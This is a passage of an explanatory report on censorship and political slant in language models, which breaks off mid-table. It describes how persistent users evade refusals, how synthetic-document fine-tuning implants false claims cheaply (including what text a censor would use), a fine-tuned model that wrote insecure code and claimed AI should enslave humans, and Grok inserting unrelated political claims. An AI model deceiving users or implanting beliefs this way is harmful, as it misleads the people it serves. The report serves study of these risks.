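The main objection is that users can evade a chatbot's limits more easily than they could evade controls on the older internet. They may need only another sentence to get past a refusal, whereas a blocked website may require special software. They can also share prompts that work. Users still have to care enough to try again after a refusal.

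How much a second layer of control helps depends on whether both layers miss the same requests. Suppose users make 10,000 forbidden requests, the model wrongly answers 10 percent of them, and a filter also misses 10 percent. If the failures are independent, the filter misses 100 of the 1,000 requests the model answers, so 1 percent of all the forbidden requests get through. If the model and the filter miss exactly the same requests, all 1,000 get through, the same number as without the filter.

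In real systems, the failures of two layers are probably partly correlated. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 requests are plainly worded and 1,000 are disguised. Each layer misses 5 percent of the plain requests and 55 percent of the disguised ones, or 10 percent overall. Even if the layers fail independently within each group, about 23 plain requests and 302 disguised ones get past both. That is 3.25 percent of all requests, more than three times the 1 percent expected if failures were independent across all requests.

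The system blocks almost all casual requests but does little to stop a persistent user. A user who asks plainly succeeds once in 400 attempts. One who disguises the request succeeds about 30 percent of the time, and has an 83 percent chance of getting at least one answer in five separate attempts.

Companies can unintentionally make the model and the filter more likely to fail on the same requests, for example by using the same list of sensitive terms to write training examples and build the filter. They can reduce this risk by having one layer read the question and another read the answer. Every extra layer also blocks some harmless requests. If the model and the filter each wrongly block 5 percent of harmless requests, and do so independently, together they block almost 10 percent.

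### The prediction that censorship would cripple Chinese AI

In early 2023 many commentators thought that censorship would severely damage Chinese language models. Foreign Policy's *China's Censors Are Afraid of What Chatbots Might Say* (2023) warned that the Communist Party's priorities might "dramatically hinder" them. Al Jazeera's *China wants AI to rival ChatGPT. Censorship makes that tricky* raised the same worry. The economist Stephen Roach (2023) went furthest, arguing that censorship narrows the text models learn from and that China would end up with "small language models". He admitted that nobody could measure the effect precisely.

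Toner, Xiao and Ding were more careful, counting censorship as one reason Chinese models lagged behind American ones, alongside a shortage of advanced chips and a weak economy. Chinese researchers had told them the gap was at least two or three years.

Early evidence seemed to support the argument that censorship would hold back Chinese AI. Baidu launched Ernie Bot in March 2023 with recorded demonstrations, and Wenhao Ma's ChinaFile article *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) calls the product a flop. But the article also reports that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have since built models that compete on the world market. *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, finds that developers abroad are adopting Chinese models because they are capable, efficient and cheap.

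By late 2026 Chinese companies were making some of the world's strongest open-weight models, although the best closed American models were still ahead. The Chinese government had proposed export controls on the country's most capable models, which would make little sense if censorship had badly weakened them.

The companies did not catch up by relaxing their political controls, either. China Media Project's *China’s Global AI Firewall*, using data from the non-profit SpeechMap.ai, describes R1-0528, DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1, as the company's most strictly controlled model up to that point. It was also competitive internationally. Roach's theory would predict that stricter controls make a model less competitive, though one company's models are not enough evidence to decide the question.

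In 2023, Lu argued that the pessimists might be wrong because political limits mainly affect public-facing chatbots, while much of the economic value of AI lies elsewhere. She gave the example of a Huawei model that detects faults in mining equipment, which is unlikely to produce criticism of the Party. She also thought that chips and talent mattered more than political limits, and that Chinese technology companies had years of practice at working with censors.

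A simpler objection to Roach's mechanism is that censored subjects make up a small part of a model's training data, and a model can learn programming or algebra without an honest account of 1989. Chinese developers can also train on foreign text, and the national standard lets them decide the proportion.

A weaker version of the prediction may still be true. The Chinese government does make developers' work harder. In 2023, as Ball and Hackemann note, it blocked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. Chinese models might be somewhat better today without such measures. But nobody can compare DeepSeek with an otherwise identical model developed without them, and the shortage of advanced chips could explain the remaining gap just as well.

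## Positions that models absorb from state-controlled media

A government that controls its country's newspapers may be able to influence a chatbot without dealing with the company that makes it. Chatbots learn mostly from text on the open web, and in some languages the state has written or approved a good deal of that text. A model built in California could therefore pick up the Chinese government's way of describing Chinese politics, even though that government has no authority over its developer. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, reserve the word "censorship" for restrictions that companies apply because a government requires them. A slant picked up from the web is closer to the other biases a model inherits from its training data.

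The political scientists Margaret Roberts and Eddie Yang studied an early version of the problem in *Censorship of online encyclopedias* (2021). They compared the word associations that software learned from Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, with those it learned from Chinese Wikipedia, which is uncensored but blocked in mainland China. The software linked concepts such as democracy and freedom to very different adjectives depending on the encyclopedia. Yang and Roberts followed this with *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023), and five colleagues then joined them for a much larger test, *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Its six studies range from the text on Chinese websites to the answers that ChatGPT and Claude give users.

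### From the newspaper to the model

The process starts with control over what people can publish. China's Publicity Department, the Party's propaganda body, sends newspapers scripts to print, while censors remove criticism of the leadership. Suppose 1,000 web pages in some language discuss the government, half favourably and half critically. If censors take down 400 of the critical pages and the state press adds 500 favourable ones, there will be ten favourable pages for every critical one.

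Other outlets then repeat the official text. In *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media*, Schlessinger and colleagues (2025) traced how quotations spread through the Russian press. They estimate that when another Russian outlet ran a quotation after a state-controlled outlet did, the state outlet's use of it was the cause about 24 percent of the time. The figure was just as high for Echo of Moscow, a radio station they use as an example of an independent outlet.

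Companies that train models collect web pages in bulk, often from Common Crawl, a free archive of more than 250 billion pages. Articles from state outlets are easy to collect because these outlets don't depend on subscriptions and often have no paywall. The New York Times, by contrast, is suing AI companies that use its articles without paying.

The mix of pages then affects what the model is likely to write. If most Chinese pages about the National People's Congress, China's legislature, call it an expression of the people's will, a model asked about it in Chinese will tend to write something similar. The effect should be weaker in English, because the two languages share few of the text fragments that models process and the Chinese state produces only a small part of the English text on the web.

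Models can absorb positions from state-controlled media without anyone intending it. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers say they have no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence models in the past, but they expect governments to try in the future. The corpora that Chinese institutions build specifically for training models are a different case, because a developer has to choose to use them.

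### Official text in the training data

To measure how much official text reaches models, Waight and colleagues used two collections of text that the state had clearly shaped, which they call "state-coordinated media". The first contains 530,694 articles published in party and commercial newspapers between 2012 and 2022. An earlier project by some of the same researchers had predicted which of about 10 million articles came from scripts by the Publicity Department or another central body, and these were the ones it identified. Some of the labels are presumably wrong. The second contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. Alibaba developed the app, reportedly in coordination with the Publicity Department.

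They then searched the roughly 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset drawn from Common Crawl. A document counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state article. The threshold was a cosine similarity of 0.2, on a scale from 0 for no shared sequences to 1 for the same sequences in the same proportions. Two research assistants checked a sample of the pairs. Even among the weakest matches, one judged 85.6 percent to involve copying and the other 94.8 percent.

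About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent. The share was higher among documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, ranging from 3.3 to 24 percent depending on the keyword. Documents about football and the weather matched at roughly the overall rate.

Only about 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news website. The ten sites with the most matches include a biotech company's, a machine manufacturer's, and one for reading fiction. Most of the matching pages repeat passages rather than whole articles, which suggests that official phrases have spread across the Chinese internet and that people now use them without being told to.

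Good Authority reports that this material is 41 times as common in the dataset as Chinese Wikipedia. For that figure, the researchers identified the material by its wording but Wikipedia articles by their web address, so they missed copies of those articles on other sites. When they identified both by wording, the ratio fell to about 12.

State media make up a larger share of web text in some smaller languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) finds 118 million state media articles in FineWeb, another large collection of web text, and reports that state media make up 17.8 percent of the Uyghur text. It counts every article from outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences, so this share isn't comparable with the 1.64 percent for Chinese.

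### Phrases that commercial models can complete

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of official text in what the models write. They selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated media from other Chinese web text, and a similar number typical of the other text. They gave each model the first ten words and asked it to continue. They counted a phrase as memorised if less than 40 percent of the characters in the model's ending had to be changed to match the real one.

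Five GPT and Claude models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the official phrases, a rate at least as high as for ordinary web phrases. With a stricter limit of 20 percent, the rate fell by about half.

The researchers found that official phrases were less predictable than ordinary ones. In a sample of Chinese web text, only 6 percent of the official openings had a single possible ending, compared with 44 percent of the ordinary ones. Many of the ordinary phrases were legal boilerplate, such as a notice that republishing an article doesn't imply agreement with it.

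A model could have learned a slogan about Xi Jinping Thought from a local government website without reading a scripted news article. The test is therefore better evidence that models have learned official language than that they have read particular articles. But the models also reproduced some three-sentence passages chosen at random from scripted articles, which is harder to explain by the spread of slogans.

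### Training a model on scripted news

None of this shows that the text changes a model's answers. To test that, Waight and colleagues continued pre-training copies of Llama 2, which had been trained on very little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted news and a second on unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length. They trained a third on general Chinese web text of similar length, with the state-coordinated material removed. Each copy's training data contained 64,000 examples in all. They then trained every copy on the same set of mostly English instructions so that it could answer questions.

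Researchers asked each retrained copy of the model 144 questions about Chinese politics in Chinese, and GPT-4o judged whether its answer or the original model's was more favourable to the Chinese government. After training on only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the retrained model gave the more favourable answer almost 80 percent of the time. If the training had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50 percent.

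All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect. Scripted and unscripted news both came from state-controlled newspapers and covered similar subjects, so the difference in their effects can't come just from teaching the model Chinese or giving it more news about China.

One question was whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the copy trained on general web text answered that it is. The copy trained on unscripted news answered that it is not and described the system as a hybrid. The copy trained on scripted news described China as a democratic country whose socialist system "fully reflects people's democracy", a fluent version of the official line that nobody had trained it to give.

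The effect also spread to other languages. It was strongest in traditional Chinese, then Japanese, then Korean, which is also how these languages rank by how many text fragments they share with simplified Chinese. English answers shifted too, but less. Answers about countries other than China changed much less, so the training hadn't simply made the model more polite about governments. A repeat with Llama 3.1 gave similar results.

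The experiment probably overstates the effect that the same amount of text would have on a commercial model. The model was trained on scripted news just before its instruction training, and models tend to retain late examples better than early ones. A commercial developer would mix the same articles into trillions of fragments of other text. The 80 percent figure also measures only how often one answer was more favourable than another, not by how much.

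### The same question in Chinese and English

If commercial models have absorbed official text, their answers about the Chinese government should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues first tested this on GPT-3.5 in November 2023. They asked each question in both languages and translated the answers so that each pair appeared in a single language. Nine research assistants, who didn't know which answer came from which prompt, then chose the answer more favourable to its subject. They picked the answer to the Chinese-language prompt 75.3 percent of the time for questions about China and 52.8 percent of the time for other questions, which is close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

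The researchers then ran a larger test with language models as judges. These are the results for questions about China:

| Model | Chinese prompt gave the more favourable answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

In each company's pair of models, the larger one showed the larger gap. Correcting the judges' choices against a sample of human ratings made little difference. Questions about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern, but several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese. This fits the explanation that the models learned from Chinese state media, which often defends other authoritarian governments.

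In WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, the researchers estimate that 1.7 percent of the Chinese-language conversations begin with a question or task about Chinese politics. About half of those they examined asked for a piece of writing, such as a school essay or a work document, and about 30 percent asked for information or an opinion. When they gave the commercial models 822 real prompts about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party in both languages, the Chinese prompts again produced more favourable answers. Some of the essays that chatbots write presumably end up online, where developers can collect them to train the next model.

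The models in the published tests are now old, so the team repeated the tests on newer ones. Messing (2026), one of the researchers, reports that every current model they tested still gives more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The newer models also complete official phrases much more often than the older ones did. Chinese models are even more slanted, but pressure from Beijing on their developers is the most obvious rival explanation. Comparing a single foreign model's answers in the two languages removes that explanation.

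### Beyond China

The last of the six studies covers 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its national language. This threshold includes Vietnamese and Turkmen, for example, but excludes languages that several large countries share. Waight and colleagues asked GPT and Claude models about each country's government, institutions and leaders in both English and the national language. They compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, a ranking by Reporters Without Borders.

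The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its own language favoured those in power. In countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were about equally favourable, or those in the national language were slightly more critical. Messing reports a correlation of -0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers in the repeat with current models, which covered 38 countries. This correlation is very strong, but it doesn't show how much any two answers differed.

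Countries without a free press differ from Sweden in many other ways, and the researchers acknowledge that this result is only correlational, but they did rule out some explanations. The pattern mostly disappeared when they asked about China and the United States in the same 37 languages, so answers in those languages aren't simply more favorable to every government. The original result held when they used Spanish instead of English as the comparison language, and when they used other measures of media freedom. With Chinese as the comparison language, it held for every model except Claude Sonnet.

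Culture is harder to rule out as an explanation. People in some countries may write more respectfully about their government even when nobody forces them to. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl and colleagues (2026) point out that a model's region of origin affects its training text, its languages and its moderation rules, which makes the causes difficult to separate. A model might also learn what tone speakers of a language expect and match it.

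Waight and colleagues also tested whether institutions other than state media can influence models in the same way. They asked models in various languages when children should receive particular vaccines, because health authorities publish vaccination schedules in a routine form. The results suggest that a model is more likely to give a country's official schedule when few people outside that country speak its language. This supports the idea that an institution can influence a model by dominating what people write about a subject in one language. The vaccine results don't show how much of the political slant comes from state control, but the Llama experiment shows that scripted text can produce such a slant.

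### Can developers remove the slant?

Developers could filter state-controlled media out of their training data. Blocking government and news websites would remove little of this material, because those sites account for only about 12 percent of the matching documents. Searching for official wording would work better, and a developer could do without the 1.64 percent of its Chinese text that this would remove. But it would lose a much larger share of its text about Chinese politics, including ordinary facts such as who attended which Party congress.

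Filtering also can't bring back what the censors removed. In the earlier example, a developer that found and deleted all 500 pages added by the state press would still have 500 favourable pages and only 100 critical ones. It could count each critical page five times to restore the balance, or rely more on foreign text. But it would then have to decide the right balance for every language it supports.

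Post-training can also weaken the slant. When Waight and colleagues translated the instruction examples in the Llama experiment into Chinese, the effect of the scripted news shrank, even though those examples had nothing to do with correcting propaganda. In the study of 37 countries, Claude's answers about individual politicians differed little between languages, probably because Claude is reluctant to judge political figures. The researchers argue that translating every question into English before the model answers it would hide the difference between languages without removing the influence of state media from the model.

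The researchers still found the gap in commercial models that had been through extensive post-training. Developers may not have been trying to close it, so its persistence is better evidence of their priorities than of what post-training can do.

Chatbots do better with specific false claims. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by NPR and NewsGuard, which rates news sources, using false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. These findings are compatible with those of Waight and colleagues, because a chatbot can reject an invented story about a foreign election and still describe China's legislature in the legislature's own terms.

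A state's influence on a model also depends on who else writes in its language. About 71 percent of Chinese speakers live in mainland China, and the rest include people in Taiwan and elsewhere who can publish freely. But the number of speakers is a poor guide to the amount of text, and the comparison with Wikipedia suggests that text with official wording is far more common than text from one major independent source. A government has much less influence over what is written in a language such as English or Spanish, because other countries produce most of the text.

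### Tone without silence

A state that controls its press can therefore lead models to describe it more favourably in its own language and to use its preferred terms for its institutions. Models are probably also less likely to mention events that few of their Chinese sources discuss, but the evidence for this is less direct because the six studies measured how favourable the answers were. This influence costs the state almost nothing extra, because it already pays for the newspapers, and it affects even models whose developers would refuse a request from Beijing.

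Controlling the media is a poor way for a state to keep a language model silent about a particular subject. Chinese censors can make accounts of June 1989 rare on Chinese websites, but a large commercial model also learns from English accounts and can use them when it answers in Chinese. The state also can't choose when developers collect their text, so this method is too slow for a name that has only just become sensitive. Newspapers also don't contain examples of an assistant apologizing and declining to answer, which teach a model to refuse.

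## Deliberate attempts to give a model chosen positions

A developer with access to a model's weights can choose which claim the model learns and when, whereas a state that controls the media can only tilt the model's tone. The developer can choose a claim, have another model write thousands of documents that take it for granted, and train on them. AI safety researchers have tested this method closely, mostly on claims about cakes, physics and recent news. They had purposes unrelated to censorship, such as overwriting a model's knowledge of dangerous subjects, but their work is the best evidence from controlled experiments on whether training can make a model hold a chosen position.

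### How to implant a false claim

In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) first describe a world in which a false claim is true. In one example, bakers preheat the oven to 450 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 350 and put frozen butter in the batter. A language model lists the kinds of document that might mention this, such as textbooks and news articles, then plans, writes and revises documents of each kind. The usual batch is 40,000 documents.

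The researchers then train the target model on these documents as if they were ordinary web text. The documents contain no example conversations in which an assistant recommends 450 degrees, so the model has to apply a claim learned from documents when it answers questions.

Wang and colleagues count a model as believing a claim if it behaves consistently with the claim in many contexts. They check this with two multiple-choice tests and an open question. In the hardest test, they show the model both the true and the false account and ask it to reason about which is more likely.

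The method worked on several models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3, for all but the most far-fetched claims. It worked well for invented news, such as a claim that twelve nations were bidding for the 2034 World Cup, when in fact Saudi Arabia was the only bidder. Scores on the hardest test fell steadily as the claims became less plausible.

One of their applications comes close to what a censor would want. They trained models on false information about hazardous subjects, and the models almost always gave it instead of what they had learned before, even when the researchers used jailbreaks. Most jailbreaks try to stop a model from refusing, so they are less useful against a model that gives a false answer instead of refusing.

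### Testing how deep the belief goes

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model given a false claim would apply it in other contexts or only repeat it when asked about it directly. The researchers implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. They compared training on documents with two methods that take less computation. The first was a system prompt, which they chose as the most convincing of 20 versions written by Claude. The second was AlphaEdit, which directly changes the weights that link one concept to another.

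Some of their tests never mention the claim. They asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly the ovens wear out. The models trained on documents and those with the system prompt generally used the false claim in their work, but direct editing mostly failed. A model trained to accept a false law of gravity also changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

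The system prompt did much worse when the models were challenged. In one test, the researchers told each model that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns and pointed out contradictions. The prompted models often abandoned the claim. The trained models mostly kept asserting it, and some tried to persuade the opposing model by citing details from the invented world.

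Longer reasoning didn't do much to help the model reject false claims either. The researchers implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, which reasons in writing before it answers, and asked it to think critically about what it knew. The model gave answers based on those claims about as often after long reasoning as after short reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens. In one case it wrote that the usual advice is to bake cakes at 350 degrees, but still settled on 450.

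Slocum and colleagues also looked inside the models using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the numbers a model computes as it reads a statement. A standard probe, trained to separate ordinary true statements from false ones, usually classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. A stricter probe, trained with other implanted claims among its examples, could still pick out many of the false ones:

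| Kind of false claim | Example | Did the stricter probe detect it after document training? |
|---|---|---|
| News from after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| News from before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
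| Blatant error | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Yes |

The model may still base its answers on a claim even if the probe detects it. Slocum and colleagues found that the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than normal web text, and suspect the probe partly relied on this difference.

These tests measure behaviour and internal patterns, and researchers disagree about how much either reveals about belief. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, which replicates some of Wang and colleagues' results, argues that measurement is the main problem in this field, because models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that can be checked. A censor has less reason to worry about this, because a chatbot that gives the required account in essays, in conversation and under cross-examination serves the censor's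 purpose whether or not it believes the account.

### What it costs, and what kind of text works

Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 per claim to generate the 40,000 documents used to implant it, or $16 with a cheaper model. The documents come to about 20 million text fragments, and DeepSeek-V3's pre-training collection is 740,000 times as large. The false claims typically began to appear in answers after 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

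The variety of the training documents mattered more than their supposed source. A model trained on paraphrases of a single description did about as well on direct questions as one trained on varied documents, but much worse on indirect questions. Attributing the claims to famous institutions, invented ones or nobody in particular made little difference. Training worked better when the documents agreed with each other and stated the claim clearly.

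If this carries over to politics, a large archive of nearly identical editorials would be a poor training set, even if it came from an official newspaper. A censor would do better with exam papers, diaries, travel guides and company histories that all mention the approved version in passing. Any developer with a good language model can produce these in a few days.

### Why plausible falsehoods take better

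Before training, Slocum and colleagues measured how much probability the model gave to the false answer in a multiple-choice question. On most of their tests, this probability alone explained nearly 60 percent of the variation in how well training instilled different false claims. Training worked better on claims that the model had initially rated as more probable.

This is probably because much more of what the model has learned depends on some facts than on others. Very little depends on whether a golfer turned down a contract in 2022, so a few thousand documents can outweigh the news reports, and nothing else the model has learned about golf rules out the new version. The law of gravity is tied to planetary orbits, satellites, tides and every physics textbook in the training data. New documents can change what the model writes about the law itself, but they leave most of that other material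 in place, and it still supports the correct law.

A model trained on a false claim can use it in some tasks and reject it in others. Both research teams trained models on the false law of gravity, and the models used it to solve physics problems. But Wang and colleagues' model identified the true law when given both versions side by side, and Slocum and colleagues' model found the error when asked to criticise a text that stated the false law.

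Training on more distinct documents helps with the hard cases. For one blatantly false claim, a model trained on 40,000 different documents gave answers that fitted the claim 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent after the same amount of training on 2,000 repeated documents.

Political claims vary in the same way. A developer could probably teach a model that a minister left office in a routine reshuffle, because few documents cover the dismissal and few other facts depend on it. It would be much harder to teach a model that nothing happened in Beijing in June 1989, because that contradicts diplomatic histories, biographies of Chinese leaders, accounts of Western sanctions and decades of commemorations in Hong Kong. The official line is easier to implant than a flat denial because it includes the disturbance and the government's use of force to end it, and differs from other accounts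 mainly on whether the government was right. But a model taught the official line might still answer differently if a user pasted in two accounts and asked which was more accurate.

### From facts to political positions

Slocum and colleagues implanted isolated facts, and they warn that connected systems of belief or claims about values might behave differently. A political position usually involves both. The claim that Taiwan is part of China, for example, affects how a model labels maps, describes elections, translates job titles and lists countries at the Olympics, and no measurement can show whether it is true.

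The few experiments on political training suggest that positions spread, but unevenly. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative beliefs, then tested them on direct political questions, broader questions about worldview, and a task that measures gender bias. The political shift weakened as the questions became less similar in meaning to the training conversations, though it still affected the models' behaviour on practical tasks. Similarly, in the earlier experiment with scripted Chinese news, answers about China changed far more than answers about other countries. A censor who wanted consistent answers would therefore need training examples from many fields.

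Anthropic reported in 2026 that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values if the developer has also trained them on different specifications of how a model should behave. A censor might be able to use this method to cover questthat nobody anticipated, by training a model on documents that explain the principles behind the official positions and then on a smaller set of example answers. Anthropic used the method to make models safer, and its results don't show how well it would work for a political doctrine that changes with the leadership.

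With all of these methods, each new claim requires another round of training. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tries to make a model believe claims in its prompt as deeply as claims it was trained on. It trains the model on many sets of documents, each with the matching claims in the prompt, so that the model learns to treat claims in that position as true. An operator could then add a new claim without retraining the model. The trained model adopted such claims more readily than an ordinary model with the same prompt, but it didn't maintain them when a user argued over several turns. Models trained separately on 10,000 documents for each claim did. A censor could use this method to update a chatbot overnight, but a persistent user could argue it out of the new claims.

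### DeepSeek-R1-Safe

Chinese developers have published at least one large attempt to retrain a leading model to follow the country's content rules. In September 2025, Huawei and Zhejiang University announced DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a modified version of DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek was apparently not involved in the project, according to Reuters' *China's Huawei co-develops DeepSeek model, improves censoring*. Huawei used 1,000 of its Ascend chips to train the model.

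*DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架*, the project page from Zhejiang University and Huawei, describes how the developers wrote training examples in Chinese and English, based on Chinese and foreign laws and on "core values". Each example includes a safe reply and the written reasoning that leads to it. The developers trained R1 on these examples and then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and is rewarded for the better ones. They published the finished model's weights.

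Huawei claims that the model was "nearly 100 percent successful" against common harmful requests, including politically sensitive ones. The success rate fell to 40 percent when users disguised their requests with invented scenarios, role play or coded text. Jackson (2025), in *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Content Rules*, gives that rate as "over 40%". Huawei put the overall rate at 83 percent.

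All of these numbers come from the developers, and none is specific to politics. The near-perfect score combines 14 kinds of threat, including toxic speech and incitement to crime, so it could hide weaker results on political questions. It also doesn't show whether the model refused, deflected or gave the official line.

The overall rate depends heavily on the mix of questions. If it is a simple average over all questions, and the component rates are exactly 100 and 40 percent, about 72 percent of the questions were direct. With equal numbers of direct and disguised questions, the same model would have scored 70 percent. Huawei also says its model beat Qwen3-235B and the original R1, among others, by 8 to 15 percent on the same test. If this means percentage points, the original R1 already scored between 68 and 75 percent, and the retraining added only 8 to 15 points of the overall rate.

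Blocking 40 percent of disguised questions gives a censor very little protection against users who are trying to get around the controls. If each attempt were independent, someone who made five would get at least one answer about 99 percent of the time. The model could still pass a test of plain questions, such as the one in the national standard, which requires a 95 percent refusal rate.

Huawei reports a loss in general ability of less than 1 percent compared with the original R1, and Jackson lists the abilities tested as knowledge, mathematical reasoning and writing about counterfactual situations. These tests give little evidence about the tasks that political training is most likely to damage, such as writing a history essay or answering a harmless question about the Chinese constitution. Neither Reuters nor Jackson reports how many acceptable questions the model refused.

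### A second model with the same name

Six months earlier, researchers at the state-owned telecoms company China Unicom had released a different model called DeepSeek-R1-Safe, along with safer versions of six smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. They published more of their results than Huawei did, in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned each model on about 50,000 examples. Some taught safe behaviour, and others showed step-by-step reasoning to keep the safety training from making the models worse at hard problems.

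They tested the models on a Chinese safety benchmark with 31 categories of risk, the same number as in the national standard. Averaged over all seven models, the results were:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to multiple-choice questions about risky content | 73.63% | 84.35% |
| Risky questions refused | 60.54% | 68.93% |
| Risky questions answered responsibly | 53.01% | 67.73% |
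| Harmful answers | 2.78% | 1.33% |

The refusal rate rose by 8.39 percentage points, although the paper's text gives the gain as 18.39.

After fine-tuning, R1's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about inciting separatism rose by 72 points, its largest gain in any category. Fine-tuning can apparently teach a model quickly to recognize what the authorities count as separatism. It had less effect on refusals. On the benchmark's questions about violations of values, no model's refusal rate rose by more than 8.35 points, though the distilled models already refused more than 80 percent of these questions, so their rates had less room to rise.

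The effect on reasoning was again modest but uneven. On a set of mathematics problems, changes in the models' scores ranged from a loss of 3.1 points to a gain of 1.1. On difficult science questions, R1 lost 1.8 points while one of the smaller models gained 5. All the models lost between 0.3 and 4.1 points on programming. A company would probably accept these losses if a regulator would otherwise block its product.

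### Training that spreads too far

The benchmarks in both projects test for expected changes, but fine-tuning can also change behaviour that nobody thought to test. In the best-known demonstration, *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. The examples contained no opinions about people or politics. On selected open-ended questions unrelated to programming, the resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original model never did. Some of these answers claimed that AI should enslave humans.

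When the researchers changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model learned to write the same code without becoming hostile in other contexts. One explanation is that the model trained on the original requests learned to act like an assistant that harms its users, while the second model learned to follow an unusual but legitimate request.

Political training could have a similar side effect. A model that learns to deceive users about Chinese history might become less honest about medicine or money. Or it might learn only that history has a different official account, particularly if the examples read like ordinary textbook prose. Betley and colleagues didn't train on political falsehoods, so their experiment is a reason for developers to check for this kind of damage, but it doesn't show how large the damage would be.

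Slocum and colleagues measured a milder form of spread. Their first models brought up the implanted claim when answering questions only distantly related to it. When the researchers asked a model what false information it had recently been trained on, it sometimes named the right subject. A censor wouldn't want a chatbot that inserts political messages into unrelated answers, or one that tells users what it was trained to hide. The researchers greatly reduced the problem by mixing in an equal number of ordinary web pages and putting a special tag at the start of each synthetic document.

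### Grok

In May 2025 Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about other subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and began to publish the prompts. Training a model too narrowly can produce the same behaviour, and users couldn't tell which was the cause.

Ball and Hackemann report that Musk publicly promised to "fix" Grok replies he disagreed with, on subjects including birth rates, left-wing violence and non-binary genders, and that the chatbot's tone changed soon afterwards. They regard the South African episode as a deliberate attempt to promote his politics, an interpretation that conflicts with xAI's account. In June 2025 Musk also announced a plan to have Grok rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then retrain the model on the result. This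 would resemble the synthetic document experiments, but on a far larger scale.

Before Grok posted antisemitic replies in July 2025, a published version of its prompt told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. In its apology, xAI blamed a software update that gave Grok old instructions for about 16 hours and made it imitate the tone of extremist posts on X. The company said the underlying language model was not the cause.

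Some evidence suggests a more lasting shift. The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok and reported that, by 11 July, its answers to more than half of them had moved to the right. This is a better measure than screenshots because the newspaper chose the questions in advance and also counted the answers that didn't move. The result still doesn't establish that xAI trained the new positions into the weights. The company had edited the system prompt several times that summer and had released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July.

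Grok is therefore good evidence that an owner can change a chatbot's politics quickly, and that a crude change can produce results the owner has to apologise for, but it is weak evidence about training. To separate the effects of prompts from those of training, someone would have to run the same weights with the old and new prompts, and the old and new weights with the same prompt.

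## Audits of what deployed models say

A shift in one chatbot's politics, such as Grok's, is hard to judge without other chatbots for comparison. Auditors therefore ask many models the same questions and sort the replies. They don't need the developers' help, so they can test any model that answers questions.

### 145 questions about Chinese politics

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, published in February 2026, Jennifer Pan of Stanford and Xu Xu of Princeton asked nine models 145 questions. To reflect what the Chinese government actually suppresses, they drew on three sources: events that earlier studies had found censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch's reports on China from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government blocked individually before it blocked the whole Chinese edition in 2015.

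Four of the models were Chinese. The other five were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 2 and an "uncensored" version of Llama 2. Each model received each question in 100 separate conversations, with the questions in a different order each time, for a total of 14,500 replies per model in each language. Pan and Xu tested Ernie Bot only in Chinese. Annotators read the replies and picked out the phrases that models used to decline. A short reply containing one of those phrases counted as a refusal.

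| Model | Year | Questions refused in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
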